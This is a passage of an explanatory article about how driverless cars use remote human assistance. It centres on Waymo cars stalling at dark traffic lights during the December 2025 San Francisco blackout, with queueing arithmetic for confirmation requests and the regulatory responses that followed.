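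Exponent found that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating. A driverless car cannot send anybody out to look underneath, but it can wait for its remote staff. Ten seconds would probably have been enough here. Koopman recommends a brief wait after any collision, even if it holds up traffic. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because it had been criticized when they stopped and blocked streets.

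### Waymo cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and many traffic lights went dark.

Three days later, Waymo published its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, much as a robot running KnowNo asks a person when it cannot narrow its options to one. Staff give advice, which the car can accept or reject, but they do not drive the car.

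The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could usually deal with them. In a filing to the state regulator the following month, Waymo (2026) described how the problem developed:

1. From about noon, the cars encountered dark signals without notable problems.
2. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began to recall some cars because its own buildings were losing power.
3. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and staff took longer to answer. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited.
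4. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began to park the cars or send them back to its depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by these cars under the regulator's definition, which covers cars that cannot proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

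Even at only two minutes each, the stops would total 53 hours. Waymo points out that some of them had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers, so we can't tell from the figure how many cars were waiting for an answer, or for how long.

### The harm from stopping in traffic

A stopped car is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can block people who urgently need to get past. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments, list 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on one day, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

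One Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. and arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. At 5:43 p.m., a dispatcher asked Waymo to move that car and was still on hold ten minutes later. A third Waymo car delayed a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars moved also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls. One person was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

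The city's records also suggest that slow confirmations were only part of the problem. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests, had to move a Waymo car that was blocking the way. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stops new rides but doesn't immediately clear the cars from the road.

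SFMTA warns that the city did not design its records to measure the effects of driverless cars, and that these effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout. It also expects that busy staff left many incidents unreported.

### When many cars ask at once

Asking for help works well when few cars need it at once. In a blackout, hundreds of cars may become unsure for the same reason, and they all send requests to the same staff.

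Suppose 60 requests arrive every minute and the staff can answer 40. The queue grows by 20 requests a minute, so 600 are waiting after half an hour. A new request then waits 600 / 40 = 15 minutes. Waymo has not published the real rates.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 15 minutes |

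If requests fall to 20 a minute after half an hour, the staff need another half-hour to clear the queue. In practice, a waiting car does not send a new request from the next junction, which limits the queue. But 600 waiting cars would still be almost three quarters of the 829 that drove in the area that day.

An unnecessary request causes the most delay when it comes early in the surge. The staff answer one request every 1.5 seconds, so an extra request at the start delays every later one by 1.5 seconds until the queue is empty. In this example, 2,400 requests arrive in that time, so the extra request adds a total of one hour of waiting. The car that sent it gets an answer almost immediately, so cars that consider only their own delay will ask too often.

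The value-of-information rule also limits how long a car should wait. Suppose a confirmation at an ordinary dark signal is worth two minutes of one car's time. The wait for an answer exceeds two minutes after four minutes of the surge. If the stopped car is holding up five others, each minute of waiting uses six minutes of car time, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer comes within 20 seconds. The wait passes that limit 40 seconds into the surge.

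From then on, the car should take its turn as it would at any four-way stop, or park out of the way if it judges crossing unsafe. Confirmation may be much more useful where a police officer is directing traffic and the car cannot interpret the officer's signals. Staff should answer that car first, even if others have waited longer.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its service and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. By the end of January 2026, it had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark an area as having a blackout. Marking an area gives the cars there more context, so they request confirmation less often.

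In effect, the second change gives every car in the area a better prior. Suppose that on a normal day one traffic light in 500 is out, and that a car fails to make out a working light one time in 1,000. A light that looks dark then has only about a 67% chance of being out, so confirmation is useful. In a marked area where 80% of the lights are out, that chance is above 99.9%, so confirmation adds little information about the light. The car still has to judge whether the other drivers will let it cross.

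The company only has to learn about the blackout once to help all the cars. In the queue example, preventing a third of the requests would be enough, because the staff could keep up with the remaining 40 a minute. But marking blackouts doesn't help with other events that confuse many cars at once.

### Criticism and official responses

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He also warned that thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads after an earthquake.

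In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car arguably should not count as fully able to operate without a human backup if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. He also notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each request separately. And if a blackout had also cut off wireless communication, no car could have received an answer.

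In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars. If all 70 had handled only San Francisco, at one request a minute each, they would have needed about 12 minutes to answer one request from each of the 829 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies responded to an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, but none disclosed how often its staff intervene.

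The answers can also be wrong. According to Senator Markey's office, every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on that claim.

No regulator appears to have published a finding on what caused the stoppages. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo would not give the number of stalled cars at a regulatory conference on 9 January 2026. Waymo disclosed the 1,593 stops three weeks later. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car.

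California has since changed its rules. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. This limit does not cover a car's own request for confirmation. Local emergency officials can also send electronic orders that mark areas for driverless cars to leave or avoid. The state adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions start on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

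Three days after those provisions took effect, Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

SFMTA had asked the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, to make emergency planning an early priority. SFMTA wanted companies to write plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them with the city. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), proposed to the commission in September, covers permits, exemptions, service areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but not emergency plans.
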